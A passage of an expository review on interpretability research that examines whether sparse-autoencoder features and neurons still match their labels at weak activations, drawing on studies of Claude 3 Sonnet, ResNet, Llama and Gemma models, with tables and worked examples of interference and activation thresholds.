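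The sample was also small. The 412 intervals came from 162 units, an average of about two and a half of the eleven intervals per unit, so comparing strong and weak intervals partly means comparing different units. One person with a stake in the result did all the rating. Blinding helps, but features and neurons may look different enough for an experienced annotator to guess which is which.

### Abstract concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

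Templeton and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features and picked four features to study closely, with the labels "Golden Gate Bridge", "brain sciences", "monuments and popular tourist attractions" and "transit infrastructure". Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 to 3:

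- 0 means that the concept is completely irrelevant to the passage.
- 1 means that it is only vaguely related, or related to a part of the passage away from the activating text.
- 2 means that it is loosely related to the activating text, or related to the context nearby.
- 3 means that the label cleanly identifies the activating text.

The strongest activations all got high ratings, and the ratings fell as activation weakened. The bridge feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. The brain sciences feature also fired on cognitive science, psychology and philosophy. The transit feature fired on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and it sometimes fired weakly on repair instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

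The scale combines distance in meaning with distance in the text. A passage can get a 1 because it names the bridge several sentences away from the activating token, or because it has only a vague connection to bridges. In the first case, the concept is present in the passage and one could count the firing as correct, while in the second the label is wrong. Specificity will also be much higher if a 1 counts as the concept being present than if only a 3 does.

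Templeton and colleagues chose the four features for their straightforward meanings and warned that these features weren't representative. They also applied the scale to randomly chosen features and found them significantly more specific than neurons in the preceding layer. That supports the view that features are generally more specific than neurons, but it doesn't show how quickly a typical feature's specificity declines as its activation weakens.

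### The Golden Gate Bridge feature at its median firing

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the bridge feature's label on the basis of its published chart. According to the post, the text at the feature's median firing is "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own scale, and the label fits only at very high activations, which make up under 10% of firings. Both figures are rough because they were read off the chart by eye. The post compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", since water is related to drowning only in extreme cases.

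Part of the complaint is that Anthropic's feature browser showed examples from evenly spaced activation intervals without giving the share of firings in each. A reader who sees five intervals whose examples fit the label and two whose examples don't may conclude that the label is mostly right, even if those two intervals contain nearly all the firings. The post suggested printing each interval's share beside it.

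A commenter replied that the size of an activation matters, because removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. The commenter therefore proposed dividing the summed activation on Golden Gate text by the feature's total activation, which gives the share that an expected value plot shows. Templeton and colleagues had made a similar argument in their paper. They didn't expect very weak activations to mean much, and they were encouraged by the high specificity of the strong ones, which have the most influence on what the model does.

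The weighting would help the label, though perhaps not enough. Suppose that 10% of the firings fit the label, the post's upper figure. To supply half of the feature's total activation, they would have to be nine times as strong on average as the other 90%. If they were only four times as strong, they would supply 31%.

Many of the weak firings concern related landmarks, so one could argue that the label is too narrow and that "the Golden Gate Bridge and similar landmarks" would fit more of the range. This argument is strongest for firings that scored 1 or 2. A score of 0 means the bridge is completely irrelevant to the passage, and if the post's reading of the chart is correct, the median firing scored 0. Some of those firings might still fit the broader label, because Claude 3 Opus rated their relevance to the bridge and not to landmarks in general. Testing this would require rating the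 same firings against the broader label.

The objection and the replies are compatible because they concern different questions. The post is about what a reader can conclude from knowing only that the feature fired, which seems to be not very much. The bridge may still be a fair description of what the feature mostly contributes to the model, which is the subject of the replies.

The distinction matters most if someone uses a feature as an alarm. The post gives the hypothetical example of shutting down an AI system whenever its "code error" feature fires too often. Weak firings on correct code would set off the alarm constantly, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors. The post's author later suggested treating a feature as silent below roughly half its maximum activation. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) also recommends a minimum threshold for evaluating features, on the grounds that a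 small activation probably means the feature hasn't detected anything.

Even someone who only wants to understand the model has reason to care about weak activations. The commenter who defended the weighting gave the example of a later feature that combines the bridge feature with one for positive sentiment. If we understand the bridge feature only at high activations, we understand the later feature only when the bridge feature is highly active. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scores features more strictly. It reduces each activation to on or off, so a feature that encodes different concepts at different strengths gets a lower score, a penalty the paper describes as intended.

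Features with more activation are not always easier to interpret when we compare whole features rather than activation bands within a feature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of total activation were systematically less interpretable than the others.

### Later measurements by decile

More recent studies mostly divide firings into deciles, so a bad result in the lowest band always concerns 10% of the feature's firings.

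Paulo and colleagues scored labels for more than 500 features, using ten activating texts from each activation decile and 100 texts on which the feature was silent. A language model used each label to judge which texts would activate the feature. Its accuracy on the activating texts, a measure close to specificity, fell towards the lowest deciles, and it fell fastest for labels written from the strongest examples. Labels written from examples across the whole range lost less accuracy in the lowest deciles, but some were too broad to be informative.

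Part of the poor fit at weak activations therefore comes from how people choose the examples for labelling, and newer work often draws them from the whole range. The labelling model in *DECODE*, for instance, gets five examples from each of four activation quantiles. But Paulo and colleagues found some decline in fit at weaker activations with every sampling method they tried, so better examples don't remove the problem.

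Researchers can study the firings on their own with a test that uses no labels. For *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose used SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They showed a reader five short texts, four of which activated a feature at similar strength, and asked which one was the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose, who served as the human readers, found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. If a reader either sees the pattern or guesses at random, they saw it in 56% of all trials and 73% of those from the highest deciles.

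Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top decile than in the bottom one. Even in the bottom decile, it stayed well above chance, and above 75% for the most interpretable features. Weak firings of these features evidently have something in common, but they may not fit the label, because the four weak texts could share a different pattern from the one in the top decile.

In a variant of the test, all five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile. If the feature had a single meaning and only switched on or off, texts from different deciles would look alike, and a model would pick the odd one out about 20% of the time. When four texts came from the top decile and one from the bottom, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. When the four came from a low decile, it almost never did better than chance. This suggests that strongly activating texts often resemble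 each other closely enough for a weak one to stand out, while weakly activating texts are less alike. The result doesn't show whether the weak text didn't fit the label or was only a less typical example of it.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) examines a transcoder feature in the same small model. In its top seven activation deciles, the feature seems to fire inside docstrings, the explanatory notes in Python code. In the bottom three, it fires in all sorts of contexts. On that reading, the label "Python docstrings" would have a specificity of around 70%, far better than the bridge feature's estimated 10%, but would still leave about 30% of firings unexplained. The labelling model saw examples from every decile and produced a vague label about special characters and symbols "used for various purposes".

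Quirke and colleagues then tried to eliminate weak activations by training SAEs and transcoders whose features could only be 0 or 1, so that a feature couldn't carry extra information in how strongly it fired. The average feature became more interpretable, but the reconstruction of the model's activity became less accurate. Some of the new features also fired extremely often, in one case on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. In the ordinary transcoder used for comparison, no feature fired on more than 10% of tokens. When the team weighted each feature's interpretability score by how often it fired, the ordinary features scored slightly higher. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information usually found in weak activations had moved into the features that fire most often.

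## Can a unit with one meaning at its peak have other meanings lower down?

A unit's weak activations that don't fit its label may fit another one. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, neuron 136 activates most strongly on pictures of snow and skiing, but many of its weaker activations come from pictures of dogs and similar animals. Someone who saw only the top examples would label it "skiing" and miss its response to dogs.

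Researchers have found units in image networks and language models that respond to one concept at their peak and to others at lower activations, but it is often hard to tell a second meaning from a weak response to the first concept. They also disagree about whether such a unit has one meaning or several.

### Linear explanations and area charts

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found the dogs by describing all of the neuron's activations at once. A linear explanation is a weighted sum of concepts. To predict a unit's activation on a picture x, one multiplies each concept's weight by the probability that the picture shows that concept, then adds up the results:

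s(x) = w₁·P(c₁ | x) + w₂·P(c₂ | x) + …

For neuron 136, the largest terms are 2.78 × "snowmobile", 2.60 × "ski" and 1.97 × "sled". A concept associated with moderate activations gets a smaller weight than one associated with the peak, so the weights roughly show where in the activation range each concept lies.

The probabilities come either from ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture. A regression picks out promising concepts, and a search then adds them to the explanation one at a time. The search stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no remaining concept would raise the correlation between predicted and actual activations by more than 0.02.

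Oikarinen and Weng drew area charts that show the share of each image class in eight activation intervals. The chart for neuron 136 shows snow and skiing at the top of the range and dog-like animals lower down. The chart for neuron 140 shows birds throughout, but different kinds at different levels. A label based on the peak would be too narrow for both neurons. The broader label "bird" would fit neuron 140, but neuron 136 needs two labels.

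An area chart shows shares within each interval, so common classes take up space even if the unit doesn't respond to them. About 12% of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so if a unit fired at random, dogs would make up about 12% of every interval. The regression partly protects against mistaking a common concept for one the unit responds to, because it gives a concept a positive weight only if that concept helps predict higher activations.

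The explanations predicted activations better than earlier methods did, though not very well. On 10,000 new pictures, the average correlation between the predicted and actual activations of ResNet-50's neurons was 0.38 for explanations that used SigLIP and 0.29 for those that used ImageNet's labels. The best earlier method, which describes only top activations, reached 0.19. The model that made the predictions was also a version of SigLIP, which gave the SigLIP explanations an advantage. With a different model, their score fell to 0.30, still well above the earlier method's 0.17.

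A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. The explanations averaged fewer than five concepts, so they may have missed some meanings. Alternatively, much of the activity may have no simple description. The number of concepts in an explanation also isn't the number of meanings a neuron has. In vision transformers, a newer type of image network, explanations averaged fewer than two concepts. Oikarinen and Weng think this is because many of these neurons either have one clear meaning or are too hard to describe.

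### A separate label for each range

A linear explanation gives each concept a single weight, so it can't describe a concept that appears at several separate levels. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, instead look for a new label in each part of the range:

1. Run the network on pictures in which people have marked the concepts, and record the neuron's activation at each location in each picture.
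2. Divide the non-zero activations into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values. The lowest and highest values in a cluster are the ends of a range.
3. For each range, mark the areas of the pictures where the activation falls within it.
4. Search for the logical formula that best matches those areas. A formula joins up to three concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT. Its score is the area where the formula and the marking agree that the concept is present, divided by the area covered by either.

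Trying every formula in the usual search would take too long, so La Rosa and colleagues estimate each formula's best possible score and skip those that can't score highest. For a single range, this reduced the number of formulas scored per neuron from about 40,000 to 129. The time per neuron fell from around an hour to less than two minutes.

La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Neuron 455 responds to streets throughout its activation range, in increasingly specific contexts as the activation rises. They call this pattern progressive specialisation. Weaker activations often correspond to general concepts such as "building" or "sky", and stronger ones to particular objects. The weaker activations also tend to come from the area around the object that causes the strong ones.

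Neuron 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. These concepts have no obvious connection, so no broader label like "street" or "bird" covers all three.

But the search always returns a label, even for a range that has no meaning. To find out what such labels look like, La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks. It mostly returned combinations of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", which match a large part of almost any picture. They then counted how often the search gave these default labels to 128 randomly chosen neurons in trained networks.

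| Range, from lowest to highest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, after ReLU | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet161, without ReLU | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

DenseNet161's activations can be negative, and those near zero fall in the middle range. The default labels are therefore concentrated around zero in both networks. A strange label for a ReLU neuron's weakest range is poor evidence of a second meaning, but its labels from the third range upwards are almost never defaults.

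Default labels also distort comparisons between ranges. Each range has its own label, and those in ResNet18's weakest range are so broad that they would cover much of a picture by chance. This can make specificity seem to improve as activation falls. La Rosa and colleagues' measure of specificity by area, called activation coverage, averages 54% in the weakest range and 22% in the strongest.

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range, though they warn that these judgements were subjective. An earlier study that used only the highest activations had put the figure at 31%. The difference doesn't show that the lower ranges are more mixed than the top, because checking more ranges gives more chances to find unrelated concepts. If each of five ranges had an independent 31% chance of containing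 them, 84% of neurons (1 − 0.69⁵) would have at least one such range. This comparison is rough, because a neuron's ranges aren't independent, and La Rosa and colleagues also counted neurons whose concepts were related within each range but unrelated between ranges.

Five formulas of three concepts each give up to 15 concepts per neuron, which Oikarinen and Weng consider too hard to understand. Their own explanations are shorter but show less clearly that the meaning changes from one range to the next.

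### Concept ranges in language models

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, took texts with known topics, such as news articles about business or sport, and plotted a unit's activations separately for each topic. Each topic's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped curve, and the curves for different topics often had different centres.

In the language model Llama 3.2 3B, for example, unit 1525 is mainly associated with science and technology. Articles near the centre of that topic's curve are about microprocessors and computer chips. Those near the upper end also cover business matters such as subscription plans, and those near the lower end also cover world news and sport. A language model identified these themes, but it had been given each article's position on the curve, so the labelling wasn't blind.

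Haider and colleagues then tested whether they could remove a concept's activation range without removing the rest of a unit's activations. They defined the range as the concept's mean activation plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, which contains about 99% of a normal distribution. They set activations to zero only within that range and compared the result with setting the same units to zero entirely. This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on the target topic and, on average, on the others.

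| Model and texts | Target, whole unit | Target, range only | Others, whole unit | Others, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87 | 85 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81 | 78 | 15 | 2 |
| Llama, news | 93 | 94 | 66 | 48 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | 99 | 99 | 91 | 66 |

Removing a range of a unit's activations damaged the target topic about as much as removing the whole unit, but it harmed other topics less in both models. This suggests that a unit's activation level carries information about the topic. The other topics stayed nearly intact in GPT-2 but not in Llama.

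The reason is probably that the concepts' activation ranges overlap. Haider and colleagues describe this overlap as limited, but their figures vary greatly. The overlap was more than half in only 8% of comparisons between encyclopedia topics for BERT, an older language model, but in 56% of comparisons for Llama on news. Two ranges of this width are completely separate only if their centres are at least five standard deviations apart. If the centres are two standard deviations apart and the curves are equally wide, 69% of the second concept's activations fall within the first concept's range.

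Haider and colleagues had also fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 to sort texts into these topics, and they took their measurements in the next-to-last layer. That training rewards a model for separating the topics. Llama had no such training, so its overlaps are probably closer to those in an ordinary language model.

### Comparing neurons with SAE features

Fereidouni and colleagues used such curves to compare SAE features with units of the model itself. Their separability score, based on the Jensen–Shannon measure, is for k concepts

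√((H(average of the curves) − average of H(curve)) / log₂ k)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score runs from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves that don't overlap.

Suppose a unit has only two levels, weak and strong. Concept A activates it weakly 80% of the time, and concept B activates it strongly 80% of the time. The average curve is split evenly, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each concept's own curve has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The score is the square root of the difference, √0.28, or 0.53. A 70–30 split would give 0.34, and an 89–11 split would give 0.71.

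The table shows average scores for Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, on three of the five datasets.

| Unit | News topics | Encyclopedia topics | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state unit | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Feature of a 16,000-entry SAE | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Feature of a 65,000-entry SAE | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

SAE features scored higher on all five datasets, and the larger SAE always did better than the smaller one. But the comparison probably favours SAE features in two ways.

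The advantage of SAE features may depend on which of the model's units they are compared with. A hidden state is the running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and its entries are usually harder to interpret than neurons. In the last layer of a vision transformer, Oikarinen and Weng's explanations had an average correlation of 0.15 with hidden-state units and 0.35 with neurons. SAE features might therefore have less of an advantage over neurons than over hidden-state units.

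The other is a rule that gives a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept. A feature that fires on only a few texts can meet this condition by chance. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), a study of where language models store facts, also warns that features may look separate by chance because each fact activates few of them.

The score also doesn't measure how many meanings a unit has. A neuron that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at three non-overlapping activation levels would score 1, the same as a unit that responds only to windmills. A unit with one clear meaning would score close to 0 if that meaning were unrelated to the concepts tested.

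### Several labels for the same unit

If one label isn't enough, a labelling model can write several. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) does this with several language-model agents. One agent reads the texts that activate a neuron most and lists every pattern it sees. Others split the list into single conditions and group the similar ones. The last agent rewrites each group's label several times, testing how well each version predicts the neuron's activations.

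The method found between 4.5 and 5.5 concepts per neuron in four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in layers of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.1, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in one Llama layer.

NeuronScope uses only strongly activating texts, so these extra concepts aren't the lower meanings of neuron 136. Its results show that a unit can have several meanings even near its peak. PRISM, a 2025 method by Kopf and colleagues, has the same limitation. According to Haider and colleagues, it groups the inputs that activate a neuron most, and a language model then summarises each group. Applied to neuron 136, either method could find snowmobiles and skis but miss dogs.

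The number of labels also depends on how finely one divides the concepts. "Snowmobile" and "ski" could be two concepts or one, so a Llama neuron with five labels doesn't necessarily have five unrelated meanings. Some of the difference between models could come from how easily their strongest texts fall into groups.

### Telling a second meaning from a weak response

Pictures of dogs activate neuron 136 at its lower levels. The neuron may be responding to the dogs themselves, or it may be responding weakly to something else in the pictures that also appears in ski scenes, such as snow. ImageNet has a class for dog sleds and several for sled-dog breeds, so some of the dogs could be standing in snow.

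The cleanest test is to present each concept by itself at full strength. This is possible in toy models, small artificial networks whose inputs are known concepts. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) switches on one concept at a time and calculates

r = largest response / sum of all positive responses

A neuron that responds with 1 to one concept, 0.3 to another and 0 to the rest has an r of 0.77. The 0.3 response can't come from a faint trace of the first concept, because that concept is absent. The study counts a neuron as monosemantic only if r is above 0.999.

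For neuron 136, one could approximate this test with clear pictures of dogs indoors. If these activate the neuron more than other indoor pictures do, snow isn't the explanation. One would have to test several breeds and backgrounds, because the neuron might respond to fur or a particular head shape.

Another approach is to hide the parts of a picture that a label doesn't cover. La Rosa and colleagues do this and compare the neuron's activations within the range before and after. A score of 1 means the pattern of activations is unchanged. If a closet by itself still activates neuron 368 within the range labeled "closet", the closet is a cause of the activation and not merely part of the scene. The average scores in the five ranges were between 0.53 and 0.68. But the scores for the weakest ranges are not very informative, because the default labels there cover so much of the picture that little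 is hidden.

If the examples share a single concept, they should also change gradually as the activation falls, as they do when the curve detector responds to imperfect curves. The street images for neuron 455 seem to follow this pattern, but nothing connects a closet to a windmill in the same way. This is only a clue, because people are good at seeing connections between pictures that are already in order.

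Zhang and Wang test whether a label correctly describes what a feature responds to at each activation level. A language model gets the label and three texts with low, medium and high activations, and has to put the texts in order. Guessing would succeed one time in six. To check the test, they made 80 artificial features, each with a correct label and a wrong one that swapped the concepts at the medium and high levels. Both labels made the same predictions about when the feature would fire. The correct label scored higher for all 80 features on the ordering test, but for at most 22 on tests that measured only whether the feature fired.

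So a label can predict when a unit fires and still put the wrong concept at the peak. But the ordering test can't show how many meanings a unit has, because a label with one meaning ("birds, especially large ones") and a label with two ("skiing, then dogs") could both put the texts in the right order.

### One meaning or several?

Suppose the tests confirm that a unit responds to three unrelated concepts, each at its own activation level. Researchers disagree on what to call it. By the toy-model measure, it is polysemantic because it responds to more than one concept. La Rosa and colleagues would agree, since they require the concepts in all ranges to be related. Fereidouni and colleagues think that such a unit "may still be considered monosemantic" if the activations for each concept are clearly distinct. Three of them, including Haider, also wrote *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, which calls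 units polysemantic if they are important for several concepts, even when the concepts' ranges are separate.

Zhang and Wang's definition falls somewhere between these. They call a unit monosemantic if the inputs that activate it above some threshold share a meaning. Neuron 136 is therefore monosemantic if the threshold is above its activations for dogs, and polysemantic if the threshold is below them.

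The best argument for Fereidouni and colleagues' view is that someone can tell which concept is present from the unit's exact activation, though not from the fact that it fired. Some evidence suggests this is useful in practice. Across their models and datasets, separability correlated at 0.77 with how selectively they could remove a concept by suppressing only some of a unit's activations.

This argument holds only if each concept activates the unit at a fairly constant strength. If a windmill is half hidden and the unit's activation drops to the level usually produced by closets, the activation value no longer identifies the concept. The same problem arises if two concepts appear together and their effects on the unit add up.

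It also matters whether the rest of the network can use the separate levels. A later neuron with a ReLU that adds up its inputs can easily respond to everything above a threshold, but it can't pick out a middle range from this unit alone. To respond only between 2 and 4, the network would have to combine several such neurons, for example as

ReLU(a − 2) − 2·ReLU(a − 3) + ReLU(a − 4)

This combination is zero up to 2, rises to 1 at 3 and returns to zero at 4. A network can learn such a combination, but a clear gap between two concepts' activations doesn't show that it has.

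When an SAE feature fires, the SAE adds a fixed vector to its reconstruction, multiplied by the feature's activation. A feature with one concept at its peak and another at lower activations therefore contributes the same vector for both, in different amounts. The two concepts can have different effects only if later parts of the model respond differently to small and large amounts of it.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that much of the disagreement comes from using the word "monosemantic" for several properties. Researchers apply it to units that fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect a concept, have a short description, play a single causal role, or can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The paper requires a monosemantic unit to correspond to a single variable that matters causally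 in the model's computation, and requires that splitting the unit further not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

Under these requirements, neuron 140 could count as monosemantic in an explanation that needs only the concept "bird", but not in one that has to distinguish kinds of bird. Neuron 368 would not count as monosemantic if later layers used its windmill and closet activation levels for different purposes, because splitting the neuron would then give a better explanation. It might count if later layers used its whole activation range to measure one thing, such as a texture that all three scenes share.

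Activation plots can't distinguish between these possibilities. That would require changing the neuron's activation and observing how later layers respond. Even if the neuron represents a single variable, that variable might not have a simple name. The post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* treats it as an assumption that people can interpret each SAE feature in isolation. If that assumption fails, "windmills, closets and amusement parks" could be the best available label for a unit with only one causal role.

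## Why do weak activations fit the label less well, and do they matter?

A poor fit at weak activations can come from the model, the SAE or whoever wrote the label. Templeton and colleagues list five possible causes for features such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but they don't test which of them is responsible. The cause matters because one can set weak activations to zero if they are noise, but doing so hides part of what the unit does if they carry information that the label leaves out.

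### Five possible causes

The first possibility is that a unit's activation reflects how strong the evidence for the concept is. A language model reads from left to right, so it often has to process a word before the context is clear. A passage that has mentioned fog, a bay and a bridge may or may not be about the Golden Gate Bridge. If a unit labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" fires weakly there and the passage turns out to be about another bridge, the firing counts as an error, even though it was reasonable given the text so far, just as a 25% forecast of rain can be reasonable even if the day stays dry.

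A unit may also respond more weakly to less typical cases. The bridge feature seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the curve detector 3b:379 fires weakly on curves that are too flat. These weak activations need not reflect uncertainty, since a text can be plainly about a different landmark.

The third cause is interference. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions can't place all their directions at right angles to one another. If a concept's direction overlaps slightly with the unit's, that concept activates the unit weakly, even if it's unrelated to the unit's label.

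An SAE feature's direction can also be slightly off because the SAE didn't learn the best one available. Finally, the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at weak activations, where the examples are more varied.

These causes predict different things about the weak firings that don't fit the label.

| Cause | Where these firings should occur | What should change them |
|---|---|---|
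| Confidence | Text in which the concept is plausible but absent | Earlier context that settles the question |
| Less typical cases | Related concepts, with activation falling as the resemblance falls | A more typical example |
| Interference | Concepts with overlapping directions, related or not | Retraining the model |
| Direction slightly off | Often concepts that tend to occur with the labelled one | Retraining the SAE on the same model |
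| Label slightly wrong | Anything that the right label would cover | A new label, with no change to the unit |

A vaguer label can fit more of a unit's activations without being a better label, so a new label also needs testing on text where the unit does not activate.

The two Arabic features that Bricken and colleagues compared differed in specificity at weak activations, which helps narrow down the causes. Both models had presumably processed the same ambiguous text, and the proxy for Arabic was the same, so neither confidence nor the label readily explains the difference. Interference or the learned direction could explain it, but the comparison can't separate these two causes because both the models and their SAEs differed. Training several SAEs on one model would help separate them, because the model's own directions would stay the same.

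The cause probably also differs between features. The docstring feature's weak activations, for example, are so varied that they look more like the result of interference or a misplaced direction than like less typical cases of its concept.

*Tokenized SAEs* gives a geometric reason to distrust small activations in general. An SAE feature fires when the model's activity points in a similar direction to the feature's encoder weights, and a smaller activation tends to mean a poorer match. But an atypical example of the right concept would also match poorly, so a poor match alone doesn't identify the cause.

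### An example of interference

Suppose a unit outputs c + 0.2u − 0.5 when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Here c is the strength of the labelled concept, and u, which never exceeds 10, is the strength of an unrelated, more common concept. The 0.2 comes from the overlap between the two concepts' directions, and the −0.5 is a bias that keeps the output at zero when the signals are very weak.

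The unrelated concept activates the unit by itself when u is above 2.5. Its maximum value of 10 produces an activation of 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the labelled concept must be present whenever the activation is above 1.5.

To see how this affects specificity, suppose the labelled concept occurs alone on 1,000 tokens and the unrelated one occurs alone on 10,000, with both concepts' strengths spread evenly between 0 and 10.

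| Activation | Labelled concept | Unrelated concept | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, to 1.5 | 150 | 7,500 | 2% |
| Above 1.5 | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| Any firing | 950 | 7,500 | 11% |

The label fits only 11% of firings, close to the rough estimate for the bridge feature. But this unit has no second meaning in any useful sense, and its weak firings would not help anyone write a better label.

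A threshold of 1.5 removes every false alarm, but it also removes some correct firings. When the labelled concept occurs alone, the unit now fires only if c is above 2, instead of 0.5. Sensitivity drops from 95% to 80%.

If the two concepts occur together, the unrelated one can push the activation over the threshold even when the labeled concept is only weakly present. When u is 10, for example, a c of just 0.1 gives an activation of 1.6. The label is correct for that firing, but the activation greatly overstates how strongly the concept is present.

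No false activation exceeds 1.5 here because only one other concept interferes. If a second one had the same overlap and maximum, the two together could produce an activation of 3.5. A real unit's direction may overlap with those of thousands of concepts, so false activations become rarer as activation rises but don't necessarily stop at any particular level.

The synthetic data in *SynthSAEBench*, for example, contain 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. About 34 are present at a time, and their combined activity is a vector with an average length of 28. A direction unrelated to these concepts would typically pick up about 28/√768, or 1, from that vector, while a concept that is present contributes between 4 and 5 on average.

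That gap is too small for rare concepts. If the interference follows a normal distribution, it exceeds 3 on about 0.13% of inputs, while the rarest concepts in the benchmark are present on only 0.05%. Even with a threshold of 3, most of the inputs that activate a unit for one of these concepts would not contain the concept.

*SynthSAEBench* also found that F1, a score that combines specificity and sensitivity, fell for every type of SAE tested when a concept's strength varied more from one occurrence to the next. It attributes the drop to weak occurrences that are hard to tell from interference.

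### Directions that are slightly off

Interference doesn't explain all of the errors in that benchmark. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic-regression probes reached 0.974 on the same kind of data. A probe is also a direction and a threshold, but both are fitted to examples marked with the right answer. Better directions and thresholds could therefore avoid much of the error, despite the interference.

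The comparison isn't quite fair to the SAEs. Each probe had to detect only one concept, and the probes covered only the 4,096 most common concepts. The SAEs had to reconstruct all 16,384 concepts with 4,096 features, which makes them more likely to mix several concepts into one feature.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe another way such mixtures arise. An SAE's L0 is the average number of features it uses per input, and researchers usually treat it as a free choice. The paper's toy model had five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One concept, A, tended to occur with each of the other four.

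An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the features for the other four concepts each came to include some of A's direction, even though that SAE had started from the correct directions. When A instead tended not to occur with the other concepts, their features included a negative component of A's direction.

This happens because an SAE with too few active features can't activate a separate feature for A every time A is present. It can reduce its average error by adding a little of A to features that often fire alongside it. In a larger toy model with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE restricted to an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions under the same restriction. Training for accurate reconstruction therefore pushed the SAE away from the correct directions.

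The resulting weak activations would resemble those in the interference example, except that u would now be a concept that often occurs with c. A bridge feature whose direction includes some "fog" could fire weakly on fog anywhere. Someone reading the examples might mistake this for a looser version of the concept, although all the concepts in the toy model have directions at right angles and are related only by occurring together.

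Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mostly examined the directions that the SAE uses to reconstruct the activity. A separate set of weights determines whether a feature fires, so their results don't directly measure the number of false firings.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the true concepts. Most concepts are absent from any given input, so most features' directions should have almost no overlap with an arbitrary input. If many overlap noticeably, the features probably mix concepts. In the larger toy model, this overlap was smallest when the SAE's L0 was 11, the correct value. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the L0 selected by the check was also the one at which the SAE's features were most useful for detecting known concepts. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low.

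### Thresholds and their cost

There are two ways to apply a threshold to the unit in the interference example. One is to lower its bias from −0.5 to −2, so that it outputs c + 0.2u − 2 when that is positive. The unrelated concept can then no longer activate the unit alone, but every correct activation also falls by 1.5. With c at 6 and u at 0, the output drops from 5.5 to 4, and an SAE that relies on the unit will underestimate the concept's strength.

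The other way is to leave the formula alone and discard results up to 1.5. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, do this by replacing an SAE's ReLU with a function called JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

The output for c = 6 stays at 5.5. The unit still misses the concept when it appears alone and c is below 2, but it measures the remaining cases correctly.

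The SAE has to learn a separate threshold θ for each feature. This is awkward because a tiny change in θ affects only inputs right at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use inputs within a narrow window around θ to estimate the effect of moving it. Training adds a fixed penalty for every active feature. The threshold rises if firings near it improve the reconstruction by less than this penalty on average, and falls if they improve it by more.

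A JumpReLU SAE discards activations that contribute too little to the reconstruction, whether or not they fit the label. If a weak activation on another San Francisco landmark helps reconstruct the model's activity, training favors keeping it.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B. At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the model's activity at least as well as TopK and Gated SAEs. Five people rated 405 features after seeing examples from the whole activation range and found the three designs similarly interpretable. But TopK and Gated SAEs also filter out small values, so the comparison doesn't show whether a threshold makes weak activations fit their labels better than they would with an ordinary ReLU.

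One can also apply a threshold after training by rounding small activations to zero. Templeton and colleagues report that this can improve specificity at the low end without substantially increasing the reconstruction error, but they give no figure for the increase. Their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so up to 35% was missing before any rounding.

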